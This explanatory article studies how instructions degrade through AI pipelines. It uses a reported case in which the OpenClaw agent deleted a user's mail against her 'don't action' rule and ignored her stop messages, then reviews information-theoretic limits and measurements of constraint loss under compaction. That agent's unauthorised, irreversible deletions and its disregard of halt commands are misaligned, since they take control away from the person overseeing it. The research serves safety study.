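# How much of a human instruction's meaning survives prompting, fine-tuning and summarisation

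## What does it mean for context to survive an automated pipeline?

Before an AI system acts on an instruction, the instruction usually passes through a pipeline, a series of automated steps that each work on the output of the previous one. Software joins the person's words to other text, a model may summarise the result, and one program may pass that summary to another. Companies also turn instructions into training data, so that a model follows them without being reminded each time. Every step can change the wording, which can change what the instruction means to the next step. This has become a practical concern because people now leave AI systems to work for hours on an instruction they gave once.

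### The email incident of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how an AI agent had deleted email she told it only to review. The agent, OpenClaw, is an open-source program that can send email, manage a calendar and do other tasks from the user's own computer. Yue had tried it for weeks on a small test inbox before giving it her real one. Her instruction, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, was to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

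The agent began deleting instead. In the screenshot Yue posted, she asks at 6:00 pm what is going on, writes "Do not do that" a minute later, and by 6:03 is writing "STOP OPENCLAW". Meanwhile, the agent runs one command after another, with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there.

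Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of messages, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reported that the post had close to 10 million views by 5 March.

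Yue said her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that in the process the agent "lost my original instruction". Compaction replaces an agent's session history with a shorter version, usually a summary, so that work can continue. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that the rule was in the ordinary chat, in the same limited space that the inbox's contents were filling. Her explanation is credible, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, later produced the same failure in a laboratory version of the task.

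This is still Yue's own diagnosis, though, and it does not explain everything. Another user suspected that standing instructions to be proactive were to blame. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed one, and that she had not worked that part out. Compaction also does not readily explain why the agent kept going when she messaged it to stop after the deletions had begun. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". Her messages contained more than that one word, but it is unclear whether this made the difference.

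IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that when Yue confronted the agent afterwards, its reply included "I violated it". The agent also saved a new rule to its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". The apology is weak evidence about what the model had in its input during the deletions, because Yue's complaint mentioned her missing approval and so put the rule back into the input.

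### From wish to action

Several components stood between Yue's wish and the deletions. The central one was a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its input is called the prompt. Part of it, the system prompt, comes from the developer or operator instead of the user, and usually holds standing rules for the model's behavior. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model reads its input, chooses an action such as searching a mailbox, receives the result as new input, and chooses again.

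A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens it to a "working memory". Engineers count it in tokens, fragments of text that average about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's Claude models. Everything in a request shares the window, and Real Python's *context window* lists the system prompt, the conversation so far, tool results and any attached files. Yue's nineteen-word instruction had to share the window with her mail.

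In short form, Yue's instruction reads: suggest deletions, but don't act until I tell you to. The intent behind an instruction is what a person wants done, including the limits and reasons they would endorse if asked, whether or not they stated them. Yue presumably wanted a tidier inbox and the final decision on each message. The wording already leaves out some of this intent. It doesn't specify whether "act" includes labelling a message or moving it to a folder, or whether approval of one batch covers the next. An assistant who had worked for Yue for years could probably fill both gaps from context, the information a reader needs to understand an instruction as its author meant it. For a language model, "context" also means the text it receives as input, and much of the trouble in this field comes from the difference between the two meanings.

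The wording can then go into a prompt, as it did in OpenClaw, or into training. A developer who wants every copy of an agent to wait for approval can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data such as sample sessions in which an agent lists planned deletions and then stops. The developer can also have people rank the model's answers and train it towards the kind they prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both methods replace the written instruction with a tendency the model learns from examples, and those examples may also fit other rules, such as "ask before deleting email" or "ask before doing anything at all".

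A prompt can also lose meaning when a long session is summarised. OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction* explains that the program replaces older messages with a summary and keeps recent ones unchanged. The full history stays on disk, but on its next turn the model receives only the summary and the recent messages. As of November 2026, when a history is too long for the summariser's input, OpenClaw reserves part of that input for the user's own older messages. If summaries keep failing their quality checks, the program uses a fallback that the page calls "deliberately lossy".

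An agent may also pass its work to another agent, which continues without seeing the full history. The text it passes on is called a handoff. Yue did not mention a handoff in the posts, but one agent could easily survey a mailbox and leave a note for a second agent that does the deleting. The second agent would then know Yue's wishes only from the note.

The last step is the action, a command to the mail program. In Yue's setup, nothing checked for her approval at that step, so the rule could work only if the model read it and followed it. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, makes the same point: "Prompts aren't enforcement". It advises users to keep lasting rules in files that compaction does not alter, and to rely on permission gates where safety matters.

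### Goals, constraints and reasons

Yue's agent carried on briskly with the job after it lost the rule. This is easier to understand if we separate a task's goal from its constraints, which are instructions about how someone may do the task. Wang and colleagues call an instruction a side constraint if removing it leaves the goal intact but makes different behaviour acceptable. In their example, a user wants to let Sarah know about a late arrival, and wants to see the draft before the assistant sends anything from now on. Telling Sarah is the goal, and the rule about drafts is a constraint that still applies when the next email goes to somebody else.

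A summary can keep the goal and the progress so far but omit a constraint. It still looks complete, and the agent can keep working without the constraint. A lost goal tends to be noticed quickly because the agent has nothing sensible to do next.

Users have reasons for both the goal and the constraint, but they seldom write them down. Yue gave none. She may have feared losing mail she could not recover, or she may not yet have trusted the agent's judgement. The two reasons have the same implications for deletion but different ones for other actions. Moving newsletters to an archive folder would have been harmless if she feared permanent loss, but the agent should not have moved them if she doubted its judgement. An agent that receives the rule without the reason has to guess what to do in cases the user did not foresee.

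Losing the constraint would not by itself explain the deletions. If compaction removed only "don't action until I tell you to", the agent still had an instruction to *suggest* what it would delete, and a list of suggestions would have satisfied it. For the agent to start deleting, the goal must also have changed, either in the summary or in how the model interpreted it. Tom's Hardware reports that Yue made the request while OpenClaw was already archiving old mail from other accounts. If the summary mentioned another inbox, the agent could have treated it as part of the same clean-up. This is conjecture, but it shows how a model can draw a meaning from the surrounding text once the words that ruled it out are gone.

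### Four kinds of change

An instruction can change in four ways as it passes through the pipeline. Omission removes part of it. Weakening keeps the content but lowers its force, so that a rule becomes advice. Distortion replaces what the person asked for with something else, and addition introduces a meaning nobody intended. The table illustrates each change with invented summaries of the running example.

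| Change | How a summary might put the instruction | What an agent that follows the summary may do |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Review the inbox and suggest deletions." | Suggest, then delete as the natural next step |
| Weakening | "User likes to see suggestions before deletions." | Skip the approval when the list is long or the case looks obvious |
| Distortion | "Clear old and promotional mail from the inbox." | Delete at once |
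| Addition | "Suggest deletions, wait for approval, and keep the inbox under 100 messages." | Press for deletions that the user never wanted |

Omission and distortion can occur in the same summary. In one session that Wang and colleagues ran, the summary left out the rule about waiting and turned a request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional and spam mail.

Weakening is the hardest of the four to catch by reading, because the text still mentions the rule's topic. A summary may even include the rule as something the user once said without presenting it as binding. This difference matters most when a second agent has only the first agent's note to go by.

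Additions should be judged with some caution, because an agent has to add some details to an instruction to carry it out. One command in Yue's screenshot would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a "keep list". Her instruction contained no date and no list. If the agent had offered these criteria for her approval, they would have been ordinary helpful guesses. They did damage because the agent acted on them without asking, so the harm of an addition can depend on whether a constraint elsewhere in the instruction is still in force.

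### Specification and translation

The gap between what people want and what a machine does has a longer history in AI safety, where the written side of it is usually called the specification. Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three levels in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that matches the designer's wishes completely, for example that a robot should move a mug from one place to another within a certain time and break nothing. The design specification is what the designer builds in, such as a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once the system is running.

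Rudner and Toner show that the scheme also applies to human organisations. Managers want employees to understand a topic (ideal), so they require one training session a year (design), and employees attend but mostly ignore it (revealed). Everyone complies with the written rule, so the loss happens between the ideal and design specifications. In Yue's case, the written rule was reasonably good, and the loss came later, between the design and revealed specifications. Rudner and Toner expected machines to go on "obeying the letter, not the spirit" of their rules, but Yue's agent did not obey the letter of its rule.

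Their scheme also assumes one design specification, which the designer fixes before the system runs. An agent that compacts its history writes new specifications as it runs. After the first summary, the text that governs its behaviour is partly the user's and partly a model's, and after the second it may be a summary of a summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, still uses the older division of labour. It sorts the building of trustworthy systems into specification and validation, design and implementation, and verification, which means checking whether a system works as specified. Anyone verifying a long-running agent has to decide which version of the specification to check it against.

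The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes alignment as a problem of translation. He starts from the falling price of computing power and information, and argues that even if software could predict the physical world in perfect detail, people would still need a way to tell it what they want. They think about what they want in terms such as "tree" or "cat", which may match nothing in the software's own model of the world, so someone or something has to translate. Giving the job to the AI is circular, because someone must first tell it to translate and explain how. Wentworth compares this to teaching English to Korean speakers who do not know they are supposed to be learning a language.

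Compaction repeats this circularity on a smaller scale, because the summariser works from its own prompt, and whoever wrote that prompt had to say what matters in a session. Wang and colleagues point out that compactors prioritise objectives, working state and next steps. A summariser can follow a prompt with these priorities exactly and still drop the rule about approval.

The comparison fits Yue's case imperfectly. Wentworth's concern is with systems whose concepts may differ from human ones, whereas her agent had handled the same kind of request well for weeks; on her account, it lost her instruction but could still have understood it. A dispute about his argument is closer to the incident. One critic held that making actions slow and reversible would remove perhaps 95 per cent of the problems, since people could halt a mistranslated plan before it did much harm. Wentworth replied that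 most of the risk lies in the remaining cases, where a translation that usually works produces something completely different, too rarely for tests to find. The critic's remedy requires a working stop command, and Yue's did not work. Her test inbox had also been too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of good behaviour had not tested the step she later blamed.

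## Is some loss unavoidable in principle?

Yue's instruction was short enough to fit in any reasonable summary, but her inbox was so long that a summary had to leave most of it out. We can use information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, to work out when a shorter text must lose something its reader will need. Its theorems hold for any summariser, however capable, but they depend on assumptions that a pipeline can violate.

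### Measuring an instruction in bits

Shannon's central quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain someone is about a thing before learning it. If X can take several values and p(x) is the probability of each, its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A yes/no question with equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. Three such questions have 3 bits between them, provided that the answer to one gives no clue to the others. A question whose answer everyone already knows has none.

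Mutual information measures how much of this uncertainty a second thing removes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone has seen Y. If X is what a user wants and Y is a summary, the mutual information is zero when the summary provides no information about X, and equals H(X) when the summary removes all uncertainty about X. Researchers can only estimate the mutual information for real texts, because nobody knows the probability of every possible wish and summary, but they can calculate it exactly for a toy example.

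Suppose an instruction tells an email agent whether it may archive messages, whether it may delete them, and whether it may act without asking first. If yes and no are equally likely for each permission, and the three are independent, the instruction carries 3 bits of information.

### The data processing inequality

Now suppose one step turns the instruction X into a text Y, and a second step turns Y into Z without access to X. Z then depends on X only through Y, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z. Under that condition the data processing inequality holds:

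I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The second text cannot carry more information about the instruction than the first did. The proof is short. There are two ways to divide up what Y and Z together reveal about X:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Someone who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

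*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies this to messages between AI agents. An agent with the full context could write the message and then do whatever the recipient would have done with it. The lowest error rate achievable from the full context is therefore never higher than the lowest achievable from the message.

To illustrate the inequality, suppose each step of a pipeline blanks out each part of the email instruction with probability 0.2. A part survives one step with probability 0.8, two with 0.64 and three with 0.512. It keeps its full bit of information if it survives and none if it is blanked out, which gives the first column of figures below.

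| Steps | Even odds, reader sees the blanks | Even odds, a lost "no" looks like a "yes" | "Yes" 90% of the time, reader sees the blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1.41 bits |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.83 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

It is optimistic to assume that lost parts leave visible blanks. A summary that drops a rule usually leaves no sign of it, so the next reader assumes there was no rule. The second column models this by having each step turn a "no" into a "yes" with probability 0.2 and leave every "yes" unchanged. Fewer parts change than in the first version, but less information gets through, because any "yes" the reader sees might originally have been a "no".

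The last column assumes instead that each part is "yes" 90% of the time. Each part then carries only 0.47 bits, since a reader who knows the user's habits can mostly guess it. This shared background reduces what the sender has to transmit, but it also concentrates the errors in the "no"s. After three steps 49% of the parts are blank, and a reader who fills every blank with "yes" still gets 95% of all parts right but mistakes 49% of the "no"s for permission. A language model that fills gaps with the most likely answer can make the same mistake. If refusals are rare and missing one does serious harm, average accuracy is a poor guide to how well an instruction has survived.

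### Rereading, asking and already knowing

The two sides of the inequality can be equal, so it does not force any step to lose information about the user's wishes. Copying the instruction preserves all of that information, as does a summary that cuts much of the text but keeps everything relevant to those wishes.

It also applies only while each step sees nothing except the output of the one before. If a later step can reread the original, the chain no longer limits what that step can learn. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of rereading in *The Decomposition Tax*. They had language models solve maths problems through a four-stage pipeline whose first stage listed the quantities and the question. Each later stage saw either the previous stage's output alone or that output together with the original problem. On 200 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, Google's gemma-3-12B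 model scored 15.0% without the original problem and 55.5% with it. It scored 79.5% when it answered in a single call, with no pipeline. A separate control on another benchmark added text with the problem's layout but almost none of its words, and this recovered none of the lost accuracy.

Rereading the original helps more after a lossy step than before it. In a pipeline with one heavily condensing step, showing the original to the stage after that step recovered 23.5 of the 25 points that full access would have recovered for gemma-3-12B. Showing it to the stage before made the score slightly worse. The later repair was better for all seven models tested, on both benchmarks. The inequality explains why the earlier repair could not be relied on to help, since anything restored there still had to pass through the lossy step.

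An archive likewise gives an agent a second way to recover information. In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B read a long document containing twelve facts. The model recalled about 95% of the facts when it could fetch the relevant passage to answer a question, but between 33% and 56% when it had only a summary that it kept overwriting.

An agent can also go back to the source by asking the user. Yue's agent could have asked whether it was allowed to delete. But an agent needs a reason to ask or to look something up, and it has none if nothing shows that something was left out.

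A receiver's own knowledge is another source of information outside the chain. "Do the newsletters as usual" is enough for an assistant who has done them before. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) reviews the classic results on such side information. The message cannot be shorter if only the sender has the side information, but it can be if both sides have it, or even if only the receiver has it and the sender does not know what it is. Compaction can remove this advantage, because much of the shared background in a long session is the session itself. For example, an assistant cannot follow "same as last time" if the summary has left out what was done last time.

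Finally, the inequality concerns the best possible reader, and real models fall short of that. Tran and Kiela point out that a model that uses a long context badly may do better with a well-chosen message. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, for example, Guo and Guo (2026) asked models to read a log of permissions that people had granted, withdrawn and reinstated, and to decide whether a service could act now. Qwen2.5-14B was right 83% of the time after 8 events and 48% after 256, which is no better than guessing. Given only a list of the permissions currently in force, it could tell allowed from forbidden cases almost perfectly, although it set its threshold for approval somewhat wrong. The list contained no information that was not in the log. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 95% on logs of 256 events and 87% on logs of 1,024, compared with 99% when it was given the list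 in place of the longer log.

### The least loss possible at a given length

Shannon also showed that a source with entropy H can be compressed to about H bits per symbol without loss, and that compressing it further always causes some distortion, a limit that *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026) applies to prompts. This is the limit for recovering the original exactly, which someone reading a summary rarely needs to do. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon added in 1959, covers the more useful case where some loss is acceptable. It defines the smallest loss that any method could achieve at a given length.

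Whether some loss is unavoidable depends on what counts as loss. In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) break a document into statements, attach questions to them, and count how many of the questions can no longer be answered from a summary. If every question counts equally, the ideal summary includes the shortest statements first, so two nine-word facts about newsletters are worth more than one nineteen-word rule about approval. Gong and colleagues allow different weights for different levels of detail, but they leave the choice of weights to the task. The theory can be used to find the best summary for a given set of priorities, but not to find out what a user's priorities are.

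Nagle and colleagues worked out the limit for prompts. In their model, a compressor replaces a prompt x with a shorter text m, and a fixed language model then answers a question from m. The rate R is the length of m as a fraction of the length of x, and the distortion is the average error in the answers. The least distortion at rate R turns out to be the solution of a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, which they rewrite in a form that a computer can solve quickly:

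D\*(R) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λR + Σₓ minₘ [ D(x,m) + λR(x,m) ] }

D(x,m) is the error from replacing prompt x with m, and R(x,m) is the relative length of m, both weighted by how often x occurs. For each prompt, one picks the replacement that minimises D(x,m) + λR(x,m), where λ is the weight given to length, and then finds the λ at which the average length meets the target.

They first computed this limit for strings of four to ten binary digits, with seven possible questions such as how many 1s a string contains or whether it is a palindrome. Mistral 7B answered the questions. Most existing compression methods fell far short of the limit. Giving the compressor the question helped a great deal. If the question is whether a string is a palindrome and the answer is yes, any shorter palindrome can replace it, but a compressor that must prepare for all seven questions has to keep much more.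 Only one method, one of their own, beat the best possible strategy for compressing without the question. It uses the question and adjusts how much it cuts from each prompt.

They repeated the exercise on ten short English prompts with four questions each. The best shortened prompts produced much better answers than the full ones, with about 70% fewer tokens when the compressor was given the question and 40% fewer when it was not. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, since Mistral did not make perfect use of the full prompts. The figures are probably optimistic because the calculation uses the correct answers to find the best deletions, and some of those deletions may push the model towards the right answer by chance.

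As a larger example, suppose a session contains 1,000 independent yes/no facts and the user will later ask about one of them. A compressor given the question in advance needs to keep only 1 bit, but one without it must keep all 1,000 to guarantee a correct answer. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate the extra bits needed without the question as the question's entropy, which here is only about 10 bits, so their estimate can be far too low. *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) proves a result closer to this example, about compressing the intermediate values that a model stores for text it has already read. It constructs a family of look-up tasks that are each easy for a compressor given the expected questions in advance. Without that information, any compressor that halves the context makes large errors.

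Colaco and Lahjouji's other bound is sounder. If a memory holds B bits, and the answer Y to a question Q is one of a fixed set of possibilities, then

error rate ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂(number of possible answers)

If a question has 1,024 equally likely answers, its answer has 10 bits of entropy. A model relying on a 4-bit memory must get at least half of such questions wrong, whether that memory is a summary, a set of notes or numbers inside the model.

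### Compaction as a one-way message

Deployed agents usually face the harder case, because they compact a session before the user's next request arrives. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) formalise this as a game in *Context Compaction Theory*. The compactor first compresses a set of items to fit a fixed budget. A question then arrives, and the agent must answer it from what the compactor kept.

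Compaction can work by selection or generation. In selection, the compactor may only keep some items and drop the rest, as a program does when it deletes old messages. In generation, it may write any text that fits, as a model does when it summarises. The coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI use generation, while Claude Code and OpenCode combine the two.

Generating a message can take fewer bits than selecting items to keep. Suppose the agent must later report exactly which of 1,024 possible items came up, and each item takes 10 bits to name. A generated message can use one bit per possible item to mark it as present or absent, or 1,024 bits in all. A selection method has to keep the items themselves, which takes 10,240 bits in the worst case, when all of them came up.

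Their main theorem draws on an older problem in computer science, in which Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question about it, and Alice may send Bob one message without knowing the question. The problem's one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer within a given error rate. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest workable budget for compaction is exactly this length. The proof follows almost immediately, because the summariser plays Alice's role and the model that later reads the summary plays Bob's. The theorem is useful because decades of results about the older problem now apply to agents.

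One of the paper's examples could easily come up in practice. An agent scans a codebase and notes which external software packages it uses. Later, the user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the codebase uses any of them. If the list could name any package, a summary that always lets the agent answer correctly needs about as much space as the full record of packages.

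The agent could avoid the problem by going back to the stored history for every request, but that would be impractical. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing an 800,000-token history into 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 cost about $13 at July 2026 prices and took more than 26 minutes. Agents therefore carry the summary forward. The theorem covers only one compaction. Later compactions that work only from the summary cannot restore what the first one lost, but the theorem does not give the rate at which further losses build up. A budget that is sufficient in theory may also be too small in practice, because a language model would have to do the encoding and decoding.

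### A test with 15,000 web addresses

Tirmazi and colleagues then used the theory to evaluate the compaction service in Anthropic's API, running Claude Opus 4.8. They placed 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, in the model's context and had the service compact them. In the prompt, they told the model that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address had been on the list, and that it could use whatever representation worked best. They then asked 200 such questions, half about addresses that were on the list.

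For comparison, they used a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item is on a list. It starts as a row of bits set to 0. For each listed item, several fixed formulas turn the item's text into positions in the row, and the filter sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item later, a program computes its positions again and looks at those bits. If any of them is 0, the item was never on the list. If all are 1, it probably was, although other items may have set the same bits by coincidence. A Bloom filter never misses a listed item but sometimes raises a false alarm. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, it needs fewer than 10 bits per item, however long the items are.

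After compaction, the model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions wrong in three runs. Always answering "no" would have been wrong 50% of the time. A Bloom filter of the same size as the summaries, about 14,000 bits, would have been wrong about a third of the time. With the whole list in its context, the model was wrong 2% of the time, so the compaction caused the errors.

Each summary was a page of prose describing the list in general terms, mentioning many fake PayPal pages and a good deal about Montreal and hockey, with a note that exact recall would be impossible. A reader could learn what kind of list it was but couldn't use the summary to tell one plausible address from another.

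Set membership is a severe test. The addresses share some patterns, but knowing that one is on the list does little to predict whether a similar one is. Each is equally likely to come up, so none can be dropped as unimportant. The summaries also had room for less than one bit per address, and at that size even the best possible filter that never misses a listed item is wrong about a quarter of the time. The model could have written more, since the prompt set no length limit. Tirmazi and colleagues note that their result covers one service, one model and one kind of question, and that a different prompt might do better.

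### What the limits mean for ordinary instructions

Some instructions resemble the list of addresses. A user may name 400 customers whom the agent must not contact, or the files it must leave alone. A summary that mentions only "a list of excluded customers" keeps the topic of the rule but loses its content, and rewording the summary would not restore the names. The agent needs the list itself or a way to look it up.

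Most instructions are much easier to keep. A rule such as "wait for my approval" is short and applies to every later request, so the compactor does not have to predict the next question. None of the theorems shows that losing such a rule is unavoidable.

Permissions that change over time fall in between. They take little space, but their order matters. A user may allow deletions, forbid them and then allow them again, and a search for "deletion" would treat all three messages as equally relevant. Guo and Guo prove that if a memory keeps b of m messages about the same permission, and selects them without regard to their order, it can be made to err at a rate of at least 1/2 − b/(m − 1). With five messages and room for one, the rate is at least 25%. Keeping the latest message that took effect eliminates the error without using more space.

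Guo and Guo also had Qwen2.5-14B maintain its own record of current permissions, which it rewrote after every 16 events within a limit of 256 tokens. After 256 events, its answers were no better than chance. The model left out permissions that it classed as inactive, and it never restored one after dropping it. In 72 of 80 runs, the final record omitted the permission that the question was about. The final records averaged only 171 tokens, so lack of space did not cause the omissions. Misreading the log did not cause them either, because the same model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly when shown one line at a time.

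## How can loss of intent be measured?

Guo and Guo could count the permissions missing from a model's record because they had generated the logs themselves and knew the right answer at every point. In an ordinary session the right answer isn't known, so researchers have to compare things they can observe, either the text before and after a step or an agent's behaviour with each version.

Task completion is the easiest thing to observe, but it reveals little about whether constraints survive. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 work on long programming and research tasks, and varied how early compaction started. The scores showed no clear change. Yet in ProgramBench, a benchmark where agents must rebuild a program from scratch, the first summary lost on average about one of the task's three rules against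 cheating (this average also includes an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex). The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the prompt.

### Comparing the words

Word-overlap measures such as ROUGE count the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. They are easy to compute and can detect large omissions, but as Gong and colleagues point out, they mainly capture similarity of wording. For example, "Get Yue's approval before deleting anything" preserves most of the meaning of Yue's actual instruction but has no word in common with it. "Action what you would archive or delete, don't suggest until I tell you to" reverses the meaning while using exactly the same words as her instruction.

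Counting the words that survive compression can reveal little about how well a model will answer questions from the shortened text. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cut paragraphs from the reading test MultiRC to a quarter of their length, either with LLMLingua-2, a compressor that deletes individual words, or by deleting whole sentences at random. Both methods kept about 26% of the words in the relevant sentences, but the model gpt-6-luna got 80.8% of answers right with LLMLingua-2 and 68.3% with random sentence deletion.

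LLMLingua-2 mostly drops common words such as "the", so it kept 48% of the content words, compared with 26% for random deletion. This accounted for only part of its 12.5-point lead, as 7.3 points remained when Yao and colleagues compared the methods at equal shares of content words. Dropping common words is also a bad way to shorten instructions, because common words include "not", "until", "only" and "before".

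### Asking questions of both texts

A second method is to count the questions that a model can still answer from the shortened text. This works even when the text has been paraphrased, and it can show where extra length is wasted. When Gong and colleagues used it, fewer questions could be answered from some models' longer summaries than from their shorter ones, possibly because the added text contained contradictions or made-up details.

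The result depends heavily on who chooses the questions, and when. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a compressor is given the question in advance: whether Pushkin was a recognised author. It keeps the two sentences about that and drops the one about his transfer from the capital, so the compressed text can't answer a later question about what happened to him in 1820. Across 300 paragraphs, keeping the sentences that gpt-6-luna labelled necessary for the known question raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 points over random deletion, but made no detectable difference on the other questions (−0.4 points).

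The ranking of methods also changed with the material. In recorded customer-service sessions, where later steps needed exact order or product numbers, choosing whole messages to keep beat random deletion by 22.3 points. LLMLingua-2, the best method on later MultiRC questions, had no detectable advantage in these sessions. A compressor's score on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

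A model may also answer correctly without using the text. Answering "no" to every MultiRC item is right 55.6% of the time. On a set of four-choice questions about long conversations, gpt-6-luna scored 81.4% with an empty memory. Yao and colleagues studied this problem with FEVER, a collection of factual claims to check against documents. When they kept sentences selected for one claim, the share of correct verdicts on the other claims was 25.2 points higher than when they deleted sentences at random. This advantage disappeared when they changed the scoring so that "not enough information" was the right answer wherever the evidence had been removed.

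The same thing can happen with instructions. A sensible model may well answer yes when asked whether an agent should check before deleting email, even if the summary it was given never mentions the rule.

### Asking a judge model

Researchers can check whether a single instruction is still in the text. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 one constraint and one compacted text, and told it to answer yes only if a reader could recover the constraint as a standing instruction, not if the text was only vaguely similar in topic. This strict test catches omissions and severe weakening, whatever the wording, but a yes/no answer cannot record partial loss. *CompactionRL* (2026), which trains agents to work across compactions, instead grades from 0 to 5 how accurately a summary preserves requirements and constraints, and repeats each grading three times to reduce noise.

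Judges need checking too. A person who labelled 50 of Wang and colleagues' compacted texts without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with all 50. Gemini-3.5-Flash agreed with GPT-5.4 on 98.5% of 1,985 cases. Such figures can flatter a judge, because two judges who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

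The two models judging the texts agreed much more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.926, where 1 is perfect agreement. By back-calculation, chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, because few of the texts had kept their constraint.

Salle and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 5 with a human reader on 110 summaries and got kappas between 0.80 and 0.96 for the three rules. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model marked a rule as present when the person marked it as missing, so the true losses were probably somewhat larger than the model's counts.

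Other comparisons were less reassuring. When Salle and colleagues used a model from a different family to judge summaries of real coding sessions, the measured share of lost constraints rose from 19% to 24.5%. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) had three judges assess 81 compacted contexts, and pairs of judges agreed on only 62–83% of them. One judge marked every rule as dropped but still matched the majority verdict in 63 of the 81 cases, which shows that a useless judge can look reliable when agreement isn't corrected for chance.

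### Testing what the agent does

A judge can establish that a summary contains a rule, but not that an agent will follow it. In Wang and colleagues' version of the inbox task, the agent deleted email without approval in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summary had kept the rule, and deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 whose summary had lost it. To measure compliance more systematically, Wang and colleagues gave a model the compacted text followed by a request and two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint.

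The raw compliance rate can overstate how much intent survives, because a model may comply with a constraint it no longer sees. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints people had written in GitHub issues (bug reports and requests for software changes). After LLMLingua-2 compressed the sessions, only 0.8% of the constraints remained, yet the model chose the compliant response 80.2% of the time. It would probably have chosen most of those responses even if the constraints had never been given.

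Their remedy is a measure called effective retention:

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the instruction) ÷ (compliance with the instruction restated − compliance without it)

Suppose a model complies with an instruction 60% of the time after compaction, 50% if it never received the instruction, and 90% if someone restates it after the summary. Restating the instruction adds 40 points to the compliance rate, and compaction preserves 10 of them, so effective retention is (60 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 0.25. The 60% figure alone would overstate how much of the instruction survived, because the model would have complied half the time without it.

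The no-instruction baseline also shows whether a constraint is worth testing. Chen's test rules include a $100 limit on purchases, which a model has no reason to follow unless told to, and a ban on disclosing a customer's social security number, which many models would follow anyway. If a model complies 88% of the time without a rule and 90% with it, the rule adds only two points that compaction could remove. A one-point change in compliance would then move effective retention by half.

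Wang and colleagues compare the compacted text with a baseline of the full history without the constraint. The compacted text is also shorter, so any effect of the shortening itself counts as retention. In their tool-use sessions, LLMLingua-2 kept none of the constraints and still scored 0.075. A summary of a session that never contained the constraint would be a better baseline.

At the other end, they restate the constraint just before the request, where a model is unlikely to miss it. In the same sessions, gpt-oss-120b complied 46.1% of the time without the constraint, 65.1% with the whole history, including the constraint in its first message, and about 98% with the constraint restated. The formula therefore gives a session with no compaction a score of 0.36. Comparing a compactor's score with 0.36, rather than 1, shows how much of the loss came from compaction itself.

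Another doubt about multiple-choice probes is that a working agent does not choose from a list of two options. Wang and colleagues repeated the test for six constraints with real tool definitions. One constraint, a stricter version of the rule about Sarah's email, required the assistant to draft messages and never send them. The model could call either a drafting tool or a sending tool.

| Condition, same six constraints | Two options | Free action |
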